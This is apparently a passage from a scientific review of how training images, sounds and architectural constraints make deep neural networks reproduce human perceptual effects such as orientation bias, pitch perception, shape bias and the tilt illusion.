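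All twelve saw the same test images, which were photographs filtered to leave only a narrow range of orientations. For each unit, the researchers computed the Fisher information, the measure behind eigen-distortions, for changes of orientation:

information = (slope of the average response)² / (variance of the response)

If a unit's average response rises from 10 to 12 over 4 degrees, the slope is 0.5 per degree, and with a variance of 4 the information is 0.5²/4 = 0.0625. The networks have no internal noise, so the variance comes from differences between the 48 test images that share an orientation. The sum of the information from all units measures how well a layer's responses distinguish neighbouring orientations.

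In the networks trained on upright photographs, the information peaked near vertical and horizontal. In the networks trained on photographs rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the peaks moved by the same angle. More units preferred the most common orientations, and those units were also the most sharply tuned. An untrained VGG-16 had almost no bias.

The networks reproduced the direction of the human effect but not its exact shape. Their information about orientation peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientation and dipped in between, whereas people are usually best at exactly vertical and horizontal. The dip occurs because a unit's response is flat at the top of its tuning curve, so the response of a unit tuned to vertical barely changes when a line tilts slightly away from vertical. Henderson and Serences suggest that recognising objects may depend more on detecting common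 orientations than on measuring them precisely. They also note that they read every unit directly, without the noise that affects human decisions and might hide such a dip.

Architecture plays some part too. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity to diagonals rose and sensitivity to vertical and horizontal fell, but some of the original advantage for vertical and horizontal remained. They traced part of this remaining advantage to pooling over overlapping squares of a rectangular grid, which favours the grid's axes.

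A grid has no such effect on colour, so Benjamin and colleagues repeated the experiment with hue. A ResNet18 trained on ordinary photographs was most sensitive to changes around the most common hues, and its sensitivity peaked at roughly the same hues as human sensitivity. When they shifted every hue in the training photographs by 90 degrees around the colour circle, the network's sensitivity shifted with the hues.

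### Why common features come first

Efficient coding assumes that resources are scarce, but these networks have plenty. Their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels, and similar networks can memorise millions of examples of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the bias comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

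Suppose a single weight w has to copy a feature whose variance across the training images is v. The error is ½v(1 − w)², so the best value is w = 1 whatever v is. A training step of size η closes a fraction ηv of the remaining gap. With η = 0.1 and a starting value of w = 0, the weight reaches 0.88 after 20 steps if v = 1, but only 0.18 if v = 0.1. Both weights would eventually get to 1, but training stops at some point, and the network remains more sensitive to the feature with higher variance. Benjamin and colleagues found this ordering in simple linear networks that learned to reproduce patches of photographs. The networks became sensitive to coarse patterns, which vary most in photographs, before fine ones.

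The timing of orientation bias in VGG-16 fits this account. Henderson and Serences found strong biases after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, and the overall bias was smaller at the end of training than at 100,000 steps, as expected if the network learns common orientations first and rarer ones later. If networks learn rare patterns late or not at all, that would also help explain why they struggle with faint gratings on plain backgrounds and why they learn cross-masking so poorly from rated photographs.

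Training images can also affect how confident a network is. People tend to feel more confident when a pattern's contrast and noise both increase, even if their accuracy stays the same. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports the same bias in networks whose training images varied in both contrast and noise. The bias disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was constant during training, and it reversed when contrast was constant and only the noise varied. In that last case, accuracy depends mainly on noise, so it makes sense for a network to be less confident when there is more of it. A confidence bias can therefore be a good strategy for the images a network learned from, even if it looks like an error in the laboratory.

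### Pitch

Hearing allows an unusually clear comparison between the effects of the sense organ and those of the environment. A voice or a violin string produces a fundamental frequency, which largely determines the pitch, and a series of harmonics at whole-number multiples of it. A 200 Hz note contains frequencies of 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. People judge pitch most precisely when a sound includes low-numbered harmonics. The traditional explanation is that the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that splits sound into frequencies, can separate low-numbered harmonics but blurs the higher ones together.

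In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of speech and musical instruments. Each of the 2.1 million clips lasted 50 milliseconds and included background noise from YouTube soundtracks. The networks received the simulated firing of 100 nerve fibres from a detailed model of the ear and had to choose among 700 frequencies between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The researchers trained 400 architectures and kept the ten that estimated pitch best.

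They then ran five classic pitch experiments on these ten networks, using artificial tones that the networks had not been trained on. The networks showed the human effect in all five, and in most cases it was about as large as in people. Across all 400 architectures, those that estimated the pitch of natural sounds more accurately also behaved more like people in four of the five experiments. In the fifth, both accurate and inaccurate networks showed the human effect.

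The researchers next changed either the simulated ear or the training sounds and retrained the ten architectures. Making the cochlea's frequency filters twice as broad or twice as narrow had little effect. Performance still worsened at around the sixth harmonic, and the best threshold stayed close to 0.3% of the fundamental frequency. These results are hard to reconcile with the traditional explanation.

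Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. When Saddler and colleagues trained the networks on artificial tones with the opposite balance, discrimination became poor for tones with low-numbered harmonics and good for tones with only high-numbered ones. This reversed the human pattern, and the correlation with human thresholds was −0.98. Training on artificial tones that matched the average spectrum of speech and music, and the way it varied, was enough to restore human-like behaviour, so the relevant property is the balance of energy across frequencies.

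Background noise was also necessary. If a tone contains 400, 600 and 800 Hz but not 200 Hz, people still hear a pitch of 200 Hz, an illusion called the missing fundamental. Networks trained in noise had thresholds below 1% even when the lowest harmonic present was anywhere from the second to the fifth. For networks trained in quiet, thresholds rose sharply once the second harmonic was missing as well as the first. Noise in natural settings often hides the lowest harmonics, so a listener has to learn to use the others. In quiet, the first harmonic is always available, so a network can rely on it.

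Nerve fibres in the ear fire in step with the sound wave up to about 3,000 Hz. Lowering this limit in the simulated ear made the networks' discrimination worse and less like that of people. Networks that learned their own first filters from the raw sound wave, with no simulated ear, were also less human-like in two of the five experiments. Neither natural sounds nor a realistic ear was enough on its own to produce human hearing in these networks.

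### Where a sound comes from

People locate sounds partly by comparing what they hear in each ear. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first and is louder there because the head blocks some of it from the right ear. Listeners rely more on timing or on loudness depending on the frequency. The folds of the outer ear also change a sound's spectrum depending on the height of its source. Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, gave networks simulated human ears and trained them to locate sounds in virtual rooms with noise and echoes. According to Analytics India Magazine's *This new AI model can tell where the sound came from*, the researchers tested about 1,500 architectures and kept ten, used more than 400 training sounds, and could set the size of each room and how much its walls reflected sound.

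The trained networks located sounds accurately despite the noise and echoes. *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal* notes that such networks also use timing and loudness at different frequencies, and the outer ear's cues for height, as people do. Networks trained without echoes, without noise or without natural sounds behaved less like people. MIT's McGovern Institute, where McDermott works, adds in *Where did that sound come from* (2022) that the networks failed in different ways depending on the kind of environment they had learned in.

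### Shape against texture

In vision, the best-known effect of training images concerns objects with the wrong surface. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to identify objects by texture. They used a technique called style transfer to repaint one picture with the texture of another, for example an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to name the object. People nearly always said "aeroplane", and networks mostly chose "elephant". The usual measure is

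shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes answers that match neither. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4.

Geirhos and colleagues also reduced the texture preference by training a network on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles, which shows that the architecture did not force the preference. People don't learn to see from repainted photographs, but infants' visual input is blurry, faint and nearly colourless, and that may be why human vision favours shape.

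### Training on an infant's view

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned decades of measurements of children's sight into a training schedule. The network starts with pictures as a newborn might see them, and the pictures improve to the quality of a 25-year-old's vision. Three aspects change with simulated age:

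- **Acuity.** The pictures start out blurred. For vision thirty times coarser than normal, the blur has a standard deviation of about 9 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** The program splits each picture into spatial frequencies and deletes every component weaker than a threshold. The threshold starts as a tiny fraction of the picture's strongest component and falls to zero as sensitivity reaches the adult level.
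- **Colour.** Each picture is a mixture of a grey version and the full-colour one, and the share of colour grows with age.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to name objects. They tried many settings of the schedule on a small set of images, picked three, and applied them to the full ecoset collection, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. All tests used sharp, full-colour pictures.

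| Training schedule | Simulated months per pass through the images | Shape bias, small set | Shape bias, full ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharp images | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Infant schedule, favouring accuracy | 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Infant schedule, balanced | 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Infant schedule, favouring shape | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The version that favoured accuracy named 65.0% of the ecoset test images correctly, against 63.0% for ordinary training, so a much higher shape bias need not reduce accuracy. The balanced version lost 4.3 percentage points. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for their shape bias, which inflates the scores on the small set. But the gain in shape bias was about as large on ecoset, where they did no further tuning, and the balanced schedule raised shape bias in all eight other architectures they tried, including two vision transformers.

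To find out which aspect of infant vision mattered, the researchers trained networks with every combination of acuity, colour and contrast development. Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but acuity development alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and acuity with colour raised it to 0.44. Contrast development alone raised it to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85 in this comparison. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

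Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes fine detail but leaves faint, coarse blotches that reveal little about an object's form. Deleting weak frequency components also removes the blotches but keeps the strong components, which carry the outline. Their deletion rule is only loosely related to human contrast sensitivity, since it compares each component with the strongest one in the same picture and treats all frequencies alike. A version with a different sensitivity for each frequency gave similar results.

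The order of the pictures also mattered. In a control experiment, networks received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order instead of from infancy to adulthood. After the first 20 simulated months, their shape bias was consistently lower than with the developmental order across three training runs, so adding degraded pictures to the training set doesn't explain the whole gain. Early training seems to have a lasting influence, because networks trained in the developmental order were already strongly biased towards shape at about 20 simulated months and remained so when the pictures became sharp.

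The schedule also helped on other tests. At the highest levels of noise, blur and bad weather, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. But Lu and colleagues did not measure detection thresholds or masking, so it is unknown whether a network trained on infant-like contrast develops a human-like contrast sensitivity function.

### Blurring only the test images

A network can also become far more biased towards shape without any new training. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images without changing the network's weights. They wanted to explain a result from Jaini and colleagues (2023), who had used Imagen, an image-generating model, to classify pictures and found its answers more human-like than those of any other network. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to generate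 pictures, or the noise used in that training, might be the reason. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail.

The comparison with people relies on error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they will agree by chance on a share of images equal to

p(chance) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

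and error consistency is

κ = (p(observed) − p(chance)) / (1 − p(chance))

Two observers who are each right on 80% of images will both be right, or both wrong, on 68% by chance. If they do so on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

The human answers come from the model-vs-human benchmark, in which people saw each distorted picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Wolff and colleagues used an OpenCLIP vision transformer, the most human-like model available to them.

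| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to human answers | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

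Shrinking the pictures as Imagen does alone raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and brought its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. The advantage once credited to generative training may therefore come largely from the lower resolution. But Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen on full-size pictures, so they showed that losing detail can produce such scores in OpenCLIP, not that it did so in Imagen.

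The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. At the size people saw the pictures, this halves contrast at roughly 6 cycles per degree. The researchers chose that value by its score on the benchmark, and they fitted the last filter in the table to the same human answers they tested it on, so both scores are somewhat inflated. The filter they took from published measurements of human contrast sensitivity for brief displays is a better check because they did not fit it to the benchmark. It scored 0.365. Blurring also helped nearly all the other models they tried.

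They conclude that blurring works because it gives the network roughly the input that reaches the visual cortex. Contrast constancy is a problem for this explanation, because most of the detail in a photograph is well above the detection threshold, where the contrast sensitivity function no longer predicts how strong a pattern looks. Constancy may be weaker when an image is shown for only a fifth of a second, but the benchmark can't show whether it is.

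Blurring could also raise error consistency just by making the network less accurate. A model that is always right agrees with a person who is 72% accurate on 72% of images, which is the agreement expected by chance, so their error consistency (κ) is 0. A model that is right 90% of the time can't exceed about 0.44 with that person, even if the person also fails on every image the model gets wrong. But at OpenCLIP's original accuracy of 78%, the limit is about 0.84, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why its error consistency was only 0.28. Removing coarse detail instead of fine detail also lowered accuracy, but error consistency stayed low.

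### What a filter implies for claims about training

Filtering the test images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 without changing its weights, so a low score doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn about shape. It may have learned both shape and texture but relied on texture when the two conflicted. Before crediting a new training set with a human-like preference for shape, researchers should check how much the same filtering raises the old network's shape bias.

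Lu and colleagues tested all their networks on sharp pictures, so blur in the test can't have produced their result. Their schedule may still have taught the networks to ignore the kind of detail that a filter removes. Wolff and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-101 with no extra training reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred pictures, close to the 0.83 of the balanced infant schedule. The networks and training images differed, so a fair test would run the ordinary ResNet-50 from the infant-vision study on blurred pictures. But a filter cannot explain why the shuffled schedule did worse, because the shuffled and unshuffled versions trained on the same levels of degradation.

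Wolff and colleagues also say that blurring images at test helps more than training on blurred images. They cite networks trained on blur by Jang and Tong in 2024, which had error consistencies well below 0.2. But those were different networks, and OpenCLIP had already reached 0.28 without any blur. Training one architecture with and without blur, and testing both versions with and without it, would separate the two effects.

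This objection applies much less to the experiments on orientation and pitch. Every copy of VGG-16 received the same test images, so a filter shared by all the copies could not have moved the peak to 22.5 degrees in some and 45 degrees in others.

### Shape bias and error consistency

Shape bias and error consistency can move in opposite directions, though both are often treated as signs of the same likeness to people. Stronger blurring kept raising OpenCLIP's shape bias, while its error consistency peaked and then fell. ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than the unblurred OpenCLIP (0.87 against 0.60) but a slightly lower error consistency.

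Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a network classifies 1,200 pictures and names the shape in 45, the texture in 5 and something else in 1,150, its shape bias is 0.90, although it recognised almost nothing. Another network that names the shape in 900 and the texture in 225 scores only 0.80.

A network with a high shape bias can also still fail to use the overall form of an object. Lu and colleagues tested this with 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a teapot made of clouds. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which has one of the highest shape biases of any network, named the hidden shape in only 14% of these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 named it in 9%, and a network trained on the infant schedule that favoured shape named it in 36%. Ignoring texture and recognising a shape are therefore separate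 abilities, and the infant schedule improved both.

Error consistency between people is a useful reference for models, but one weakness of the measure is that this figure is not a ceiling. People agree with one another at only 0.43, yet Wolff and colleagues calculate that an ideal model with an accuracy of 0.67 could reach 0.674 with the same people. This is possible because a model can match what most observers do, while each person also makes errors of their own.

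The score also depends on how hard the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers from the same benchmark and ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much they lowered human accuracy. In the hardest group, people were guessing and hardly agreed on which images they got wrong, so a model's agreement with them is not very informative. Difficulty shaped the pattern of human errors much more than the type of distortion did. Many comparisons average over all strengths of a distortion, and so mix conditions in which people behave differently. The models generally did not match the consistency between people at any usable level of difficulty.

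Error consistency counts only whether an answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, the two count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. On this measure, several models came close to the level of agreement between people for moderately difficult pictures, though their error consistency remained lower.

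## Which built-in constraints bring networks closer to human perception?

Retraining a network on new pictures can make its sensitivity more or less like people's. Researchers can also build part of the visual system into the network, such as fixed filters, connections between neighbouring units, or a first stage of training on shapes. The projects below tried this, though several measured only how well the network named objects in damaged pictures, not whether it showed a human perceptual effect.

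### What a constraint saves and what it costs

A constraint rules out some solutions. If a good solution is among those that remain, the network needs fewer examples to find it. If not, extra data can't help. Linear regression shows this in its simplest form. A model with p adjustable numbers, fitted to n examples whose noise has variance σ², makes an average error on new examples (beyond the noise itself) of about

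error ≈ B + σ²p/n

B is the error of the best model that the constraint allows. Suppose σ² = 1, a free model has p = 1,000 and B = 0, and a constrained model has p = 10 and a slightly wrong formula, so that B = 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the free model's error is 1 and the constrained model's is 0.11. With 100,000 examples, the errors are 0.01 and 0.10. The errors are equal at 9,900 examples, and the free model's is lower beyond that. If the formula were exactly right (B = 0), the constrained model would have the lower error at any number of examples.

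Deep networks follow this formula only loosely, but they face a similar trade-off. The 12-number gain-control model that predicted visible distortions well had a nearly correct constraint. In PerceptNet, however, combining two filter formulas lowered the network's fit to the ratings.

A network that shows a perceptual effect because its designers built the effect into its layers is weak evidence about why people have it. The evidence is stronger if the effect follows from a more general constraint, and stronger still if the same constraint produces other effects that the designers were not trying to reproduce.

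### A simulated visual cortex at the front

Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), first measured how well each of 30 networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of 102 cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques. They also measured how often each network still named objects correctly after an adversarial attack computed from the network's own weights. The two measures correlated at 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks trained on such attacks.

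They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a model of the primary visual cortex whose weights never change. The model works in three steps:

- **Filters.** It applies 512 channels of Gabor filters, with frequencies, orientations and sizes drawn at random from published measurements of real cells.
- **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the channels pass positive responses and block negative ones. The other half combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the response insensitive to the exact position of the stripes.
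- **Noise.** Each unit's response receives random noise with a variance equal to the response itself, as in real cells.

The noise has a larger standard deviation than the average response. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match real cells over 25 milliseconds, which gives an average of 0.324 spikes and a standard deviation of √0.324 = 0.57. The later layers therefore have to combine many units to get a reliable signal.

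The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each of four versions of ResNet50 named correctly. The corrupted pictures contain noise, blur, bad weather or digital damage.

| Version of ResNet50 | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Trained on adversarial attacks | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Trained on adversarial noise and repainted photographs | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
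| With the simulated cortex | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

The simulated cortex lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 percentage points. It protected against adversarial attacks almost as well as training on them did, but helped little with corrupted images. Dapello and colleagues found the same protection when they added the front end to AlexNet and CORnet-S. They had not tuned it for robustness, so this benefit came from a more general constraint.

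They next removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
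| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

Most of VOneNet's protection from attacks depends on its noise, but noise alone is not enough. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50, it gave less than half of VOneNet's total gain. Combining the noise with Gabor filters more than doubled its benefit. When they kept the noise during training but switched it off during the attack, more than half of the gain remained, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned.

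The exact mix of filters in VOneNet hardly affected its robustness, as long as the settings stayed within the range found in real cells. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), a follow-up that adapted VOneNet to images 64 pixels wide, makes a stricter claim in its title. Both can be right if filters drawn evenly from the biological range already resemble the cortex closely enough. But resemblance to the cortex can't fully explain the robustness, because VOneNet predicts the responses of real cells about equally well with and without noise, and only the noisy version resists attacks well.

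None of this shows that VOneNet has human-like masking or contrast sensitivity. Its front end has no divisive normalisation, so any masking would have to come from the later, trained layers. Dapello and colleagues suggest adding normalisation, the influence of a cell's surroundings, and the stages of vision before the cortex. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) followed the last suggestion in EVNets by placing a model of those earlier stages in front of the simulated cortex.

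The noise could also be useful for perceptual tests, because it gives VOneNet an internal standard for what is visible, which most networks lack. A researcher could predict VOneNet's thresholds much as Hassan and colleagues did for their model of masking.

### Filters that block shortcuts

Fixed filters can also stop a network from relying on patterns that people ignore. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added such patterns to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. In one version, each training picture had one altered pixel whose position and colour depended on the category. In two others, each picture had a layer of noise whose statistics depended on the category.

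VGG-16 and ResNet-101 named the objects almost perfectly when the test pictures contained the same clues as the training pictures, although each clue was only one of a picture's 50,176 pixels. Without the clues, their accuracy fell to about chance. When Malhotra and colleagues gave each category another category's pixel, accuracy fell to chance or below, because the networks named the category that the pixel had marked in training. Standard techniques against overfitting made no difference.

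The pixel reduced accuracy even when it was missing from some of the training pictures. When 90% of them contained it, the network's accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network that had never seen the pixel.

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters (eight orientations, four stripe positions and two shapes). A single altered pixel affects such a filter through only one weight, while the edge of an object affects it through many. When each cycle of the filters' stripes spanned at least 4 or 5 pixels, the altered pixel and the black-and-white speckle no longer affected accuracy, but the third clue, a shift in brightness with added noise, still had some effect. The result held over a wide range of filter widths, which suggests that the form of the filters matters more than their exact settings, as in VOneNet.

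The constraint also lowered accuracy on the unaltered pictures from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues argue that this loss reflects how much ordinary networks depend on fine detail that people ignore. As they acknowledge, that is probably only part of the reason, because the network also lost colour and had filters of only one frequency at a time, whereas people see colour and many frequencies together. VOneNet, which has varied filters, lost only 3.9 points, although on different pictures.

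The filters removed only one type of shortcut and did not produce a preference for shape. Malhotra and colleagues expect that a network would still rely on any misleading clue coarse enough to pass through the filters. They followed up this work in Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*.

### Neighbours that suppress and support one another

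The tilt illusion is the clearest case of a perceptual effect that emerged from a general constraint. When a striped disc sits on a striped background with a slightly different orientation, the disc seems to tilt away from the background. When the orientations differ more, the disc seems to tilt slightly towards the background.

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection*, built γ-Net, a network with recurrent connections, through which units influence their neighbours repeatedly while the network processes one picture. Its design follows a model of the visual cortex that Mély and colleagues published in 2018 and tuned by hand to explain visual illusions. In γ-Net, training sets the connections instead.

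Each of the network's eight time steps has a suppression stage and a facilitation stage. In the suppression stage, a unit with input Z and previous output H becomes

S = [Z − (αH + μ)C]₊

C is a weighted sum of the activity of nearby units, α and μ are learned in training, and the brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero. Suppression therefore grows with the unit's own output. If Z = 1, α = 1, μ = 0.2 and C = 0.5, then S is 0.9 for a unit that was silent (H = 0) and 0.4 for one that was active (H = 1). In the facilitation stage, nearby units add to what remains. γ-Net applies these stages both within layers and from higher layers back to lower ones.

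A small example shows how suppression can cause the illusion. Suppose three units prefer −15, 0 and 15 degrees and respond 0.5, 1 and 0.5 to a vertical disc. The average orientation, weighted by the responses, is 0 degrees. A background at 15 degrees mostly suppresses the units closest to its own orientation, so the responses might become 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is now (−7.5 + 3)/1.5 = −3 degrees, away from the background. If a background at a very different angle instead raises the third response from 0.5 to 0.7, the average moves about 1.4 degrees towards that background.

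Linsley and colleagues trained γ-Net to find the outlines of objects in BSDS500, a collection of photographs with outlines drawn by people. They did not train it on illusions. On a score that rewards finding the outlines without marking false ones, γ-Net reached 0.802, people 0.803, and BDCN, the best feedforward network, 0.806. But γ-Net trained on a tenth of the photographs did as well as BDCN trained on all of them. It also needed fewer images than a leading network to find cell membranes in microscope pictures of mouse tissue.

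To test for the tilt illusion, Linsley and colleagues froze each network and trained a small decoder to read the orientation of 100,000 uniform striped patterns. They then showed the decoder 1,000 patterns whose centre and background differed in orientation. With γ-Net, as with people, the decoded orientation of the centre shifted away from the background's when the two were similar and towards it when they were dissimilar. BDCN did not show this illusion. Biscione and colleagues recommend the same kind of test in their toolbox and specify that the shift away should be strongest at a difference of around 20 degrees, and that the centre should shift towards the background at 70 to 80 degrees.

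Linsley and colleagues next tried to remove the illusion. They retrained γ-Net to report the centre's true orientation in the illusory patterns, keeping the decoder fixed so that only the network could change. A control copy received the same retraining on uniform patterns, which cause no illusion. The copy without the illusion was significantly worse than the control at finding outlines in photographs. It marked more local edges, such as those inside an object, and fewer object boundaries.

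This suggests that the illusion is a by-product of using context. A zebra's stripes are strong edges, and only their surroundings show that they are not the animal's outline. γ-Net gradually suppressed the stripes over its eight steps. A network that learns to ignore the background of a striped disc loses some of its ability to suppress such edges. The experiment does not show that the illusion itself is useful.

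The illusion depended on γ-Net's built-in design as well as its training. Linsley and colleagues gave the network separate stages of suppression and facilitation, taken from a model built to explain illusions, which made the effect possible but did not guarantee it. Of the versions with some components removed, only one showed the full illusion. That version kept broad connections within layers, but it detected outlines less well than the complete network.

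The main drawback of γ-Net is that it takes much longer to train than feedforward networks. Linsley and colleagues tested only the tilt illusion, but they expect similar networks to show illusions of colour, motion and depth because the original model explains those too.

### Grouping by agreement

Capsule networks are the most direct attempt to build in grouping. A capsule is a group of units that together represent one feature and its properties, such as position and orientation. Capsules in one layer predict the activity of capsules in the next, and a repeated procedure called routing by agreement strengthens the predictions that match. Doerig and colleagues found that these networks reproduce uncrowding, in which adding more squares around a target makes the target easier to see.

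Suppose a picture contains a tilted triangle and a tilted rectangle. The triangle could be the roof of an upside-down house or the sail of a tilted boat. The rectangle could be the wall of a tilted house or the hull of a tilted boat. The two shapes imply different orientations for the house but the same orientation for the boat, so routing strengthens the boat capsule and weakens the house capsule.

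In crowding, the target and a single surrounding square end up in the same capsule, which cannot represent two objects well. When there are several squares, the outputs of more capsules agree on the presence of a group of squares. The group is then represented in a separate capsule, so the target no longer shares a capsule with the squares.

Doerig and colleagues also tested the networks on the time course of crowding, which the routing procedure was not designed to explain. They trained 43 capsule networks and varied the number of routing rounds from one to eight. More rounds greatly reduced errors with boxes but made little difference with lines, just as longer viewing helps people with boxes but not with lines.

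The networks also made mistakes that people don't make. In a few cases, they showed uncrowding when two different shapes alternated around the target. Pictures rebuilt from the capsules suggest that the networks had confused some shapes, such as diamonds and stars, and treated them as one group.

Doerig and colleagues built part of the human behaviour into the training by showing the networks only groups of identical shapes, which taught them in advance what counts as a group. They acknowledge this, but note that the architectures that failed had the same training. They expect that training on natural images would teach capsule networks similar groups, but routing was too slow for a collection the size of ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues later produced uncrowding in a feedforward VGG19, so routing can produce the effect but is not required for it.

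### Shapes and surfaces before objects

A constraint can also act through the order of training instead of the architecture. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on David Marr's proposal that vision works out boundaries and surfaces before it recognises objects. Contrastive learning usually skips these early stages. It trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered versions of one photograph and different features to different photographs.

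Li and colleagues added a stage based on silhouettes. A separate program cuts out the main object in each photograph as a plain shape. The network turns the silhouettes into features, and a clustering method groups similar ones. The centre of each cluster is a shape prototype. Training then pulls the features v of the full photograph towards its own prototype s_p and away from the others by minimising

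loss = −log( exp(v·s_p/φ_p) / Σⱼ exp(v·sⱼ/φⱼ) )

where φ reflects how tightly each cluster is packed. With two prototypes and scores v·s/φ of 2 for the right one and 1 for the wrong one, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Raising the first score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.13.

Two other versions of the method use surface cues. An algorithm splits each photograph into a reflectance picture (the colour and lightness of the surfaces) and a shading picture (the pattern of light falling on them). Each version trains the network to give the photograph features similar to those of one of these two pictures. The table shows the accuracy of a small ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet categories after 100 and 400 passes through the training photographs. MoCoV2 is a standard contrastive method.

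| Training | Accuracy after 100 passes | Accuracy after 400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV2 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
| Silhouettes | 70.2 | 71.8 |
| Reflectance | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| Shading | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Silhouettes for 100 passes, then MoCoV2 for 300 | – | 78.0 |

Making a network group images by silhouette helped a lot early in training but hurt later. Objects of one kind often have similar outlines, so sorting by shape is a good first step towards naming them. But a ball and an orange have the same silhouette, and a network that must group them together can't learn to tell them apart. Li and colleagues found that the clusters matched the object categories better and better early in training, then steadily worse. Dropping the constraint after 100 passes through the training data kept most of the early benefit and avoided the later decline. With another contrastive method, starting with silhouettes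 cut the number of passes needed for the same accuracy by more than half.

Each cue also helped with tasks that depend on the same information. Reflectance helped networks divide scenes into labelled regions but did little for estimating depth, while shading did the reverse. Silhouettes helped with both, even though they contain no depth information, so the gain in depth estimation was not simply built in.

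The network trained on silhouettes was the only one with a shape bias above 0.5, and it was also more accurate across 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. Its shape bias is weaker evidence than its accuracy, because silhouettes were chosen to encourage that bias and blurring the test pictures can raise an ordinary network's score even more. The network with the highest shape bias was also not the best at naming objects.

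It is unclear how well a bias from early training survives later training. Lu and colleagues found that networks trained on an infant's view of the world kept their preference for shape when the pictures became sharp. But when Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ordinary pictures and then on the same pictures with an added pixel that predicted the object's category, its accuracy on pictures without the pixel fell from nearly 90% to about chance. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra et al. (2022) compared how people and networks learn new objects, and found differences even when they had pretrained the network to prefer shape and frozen its filters. They conclude that existing biases limit what people learn, while a network follows whatever statistics its new examples contain.

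### Contours without an edge

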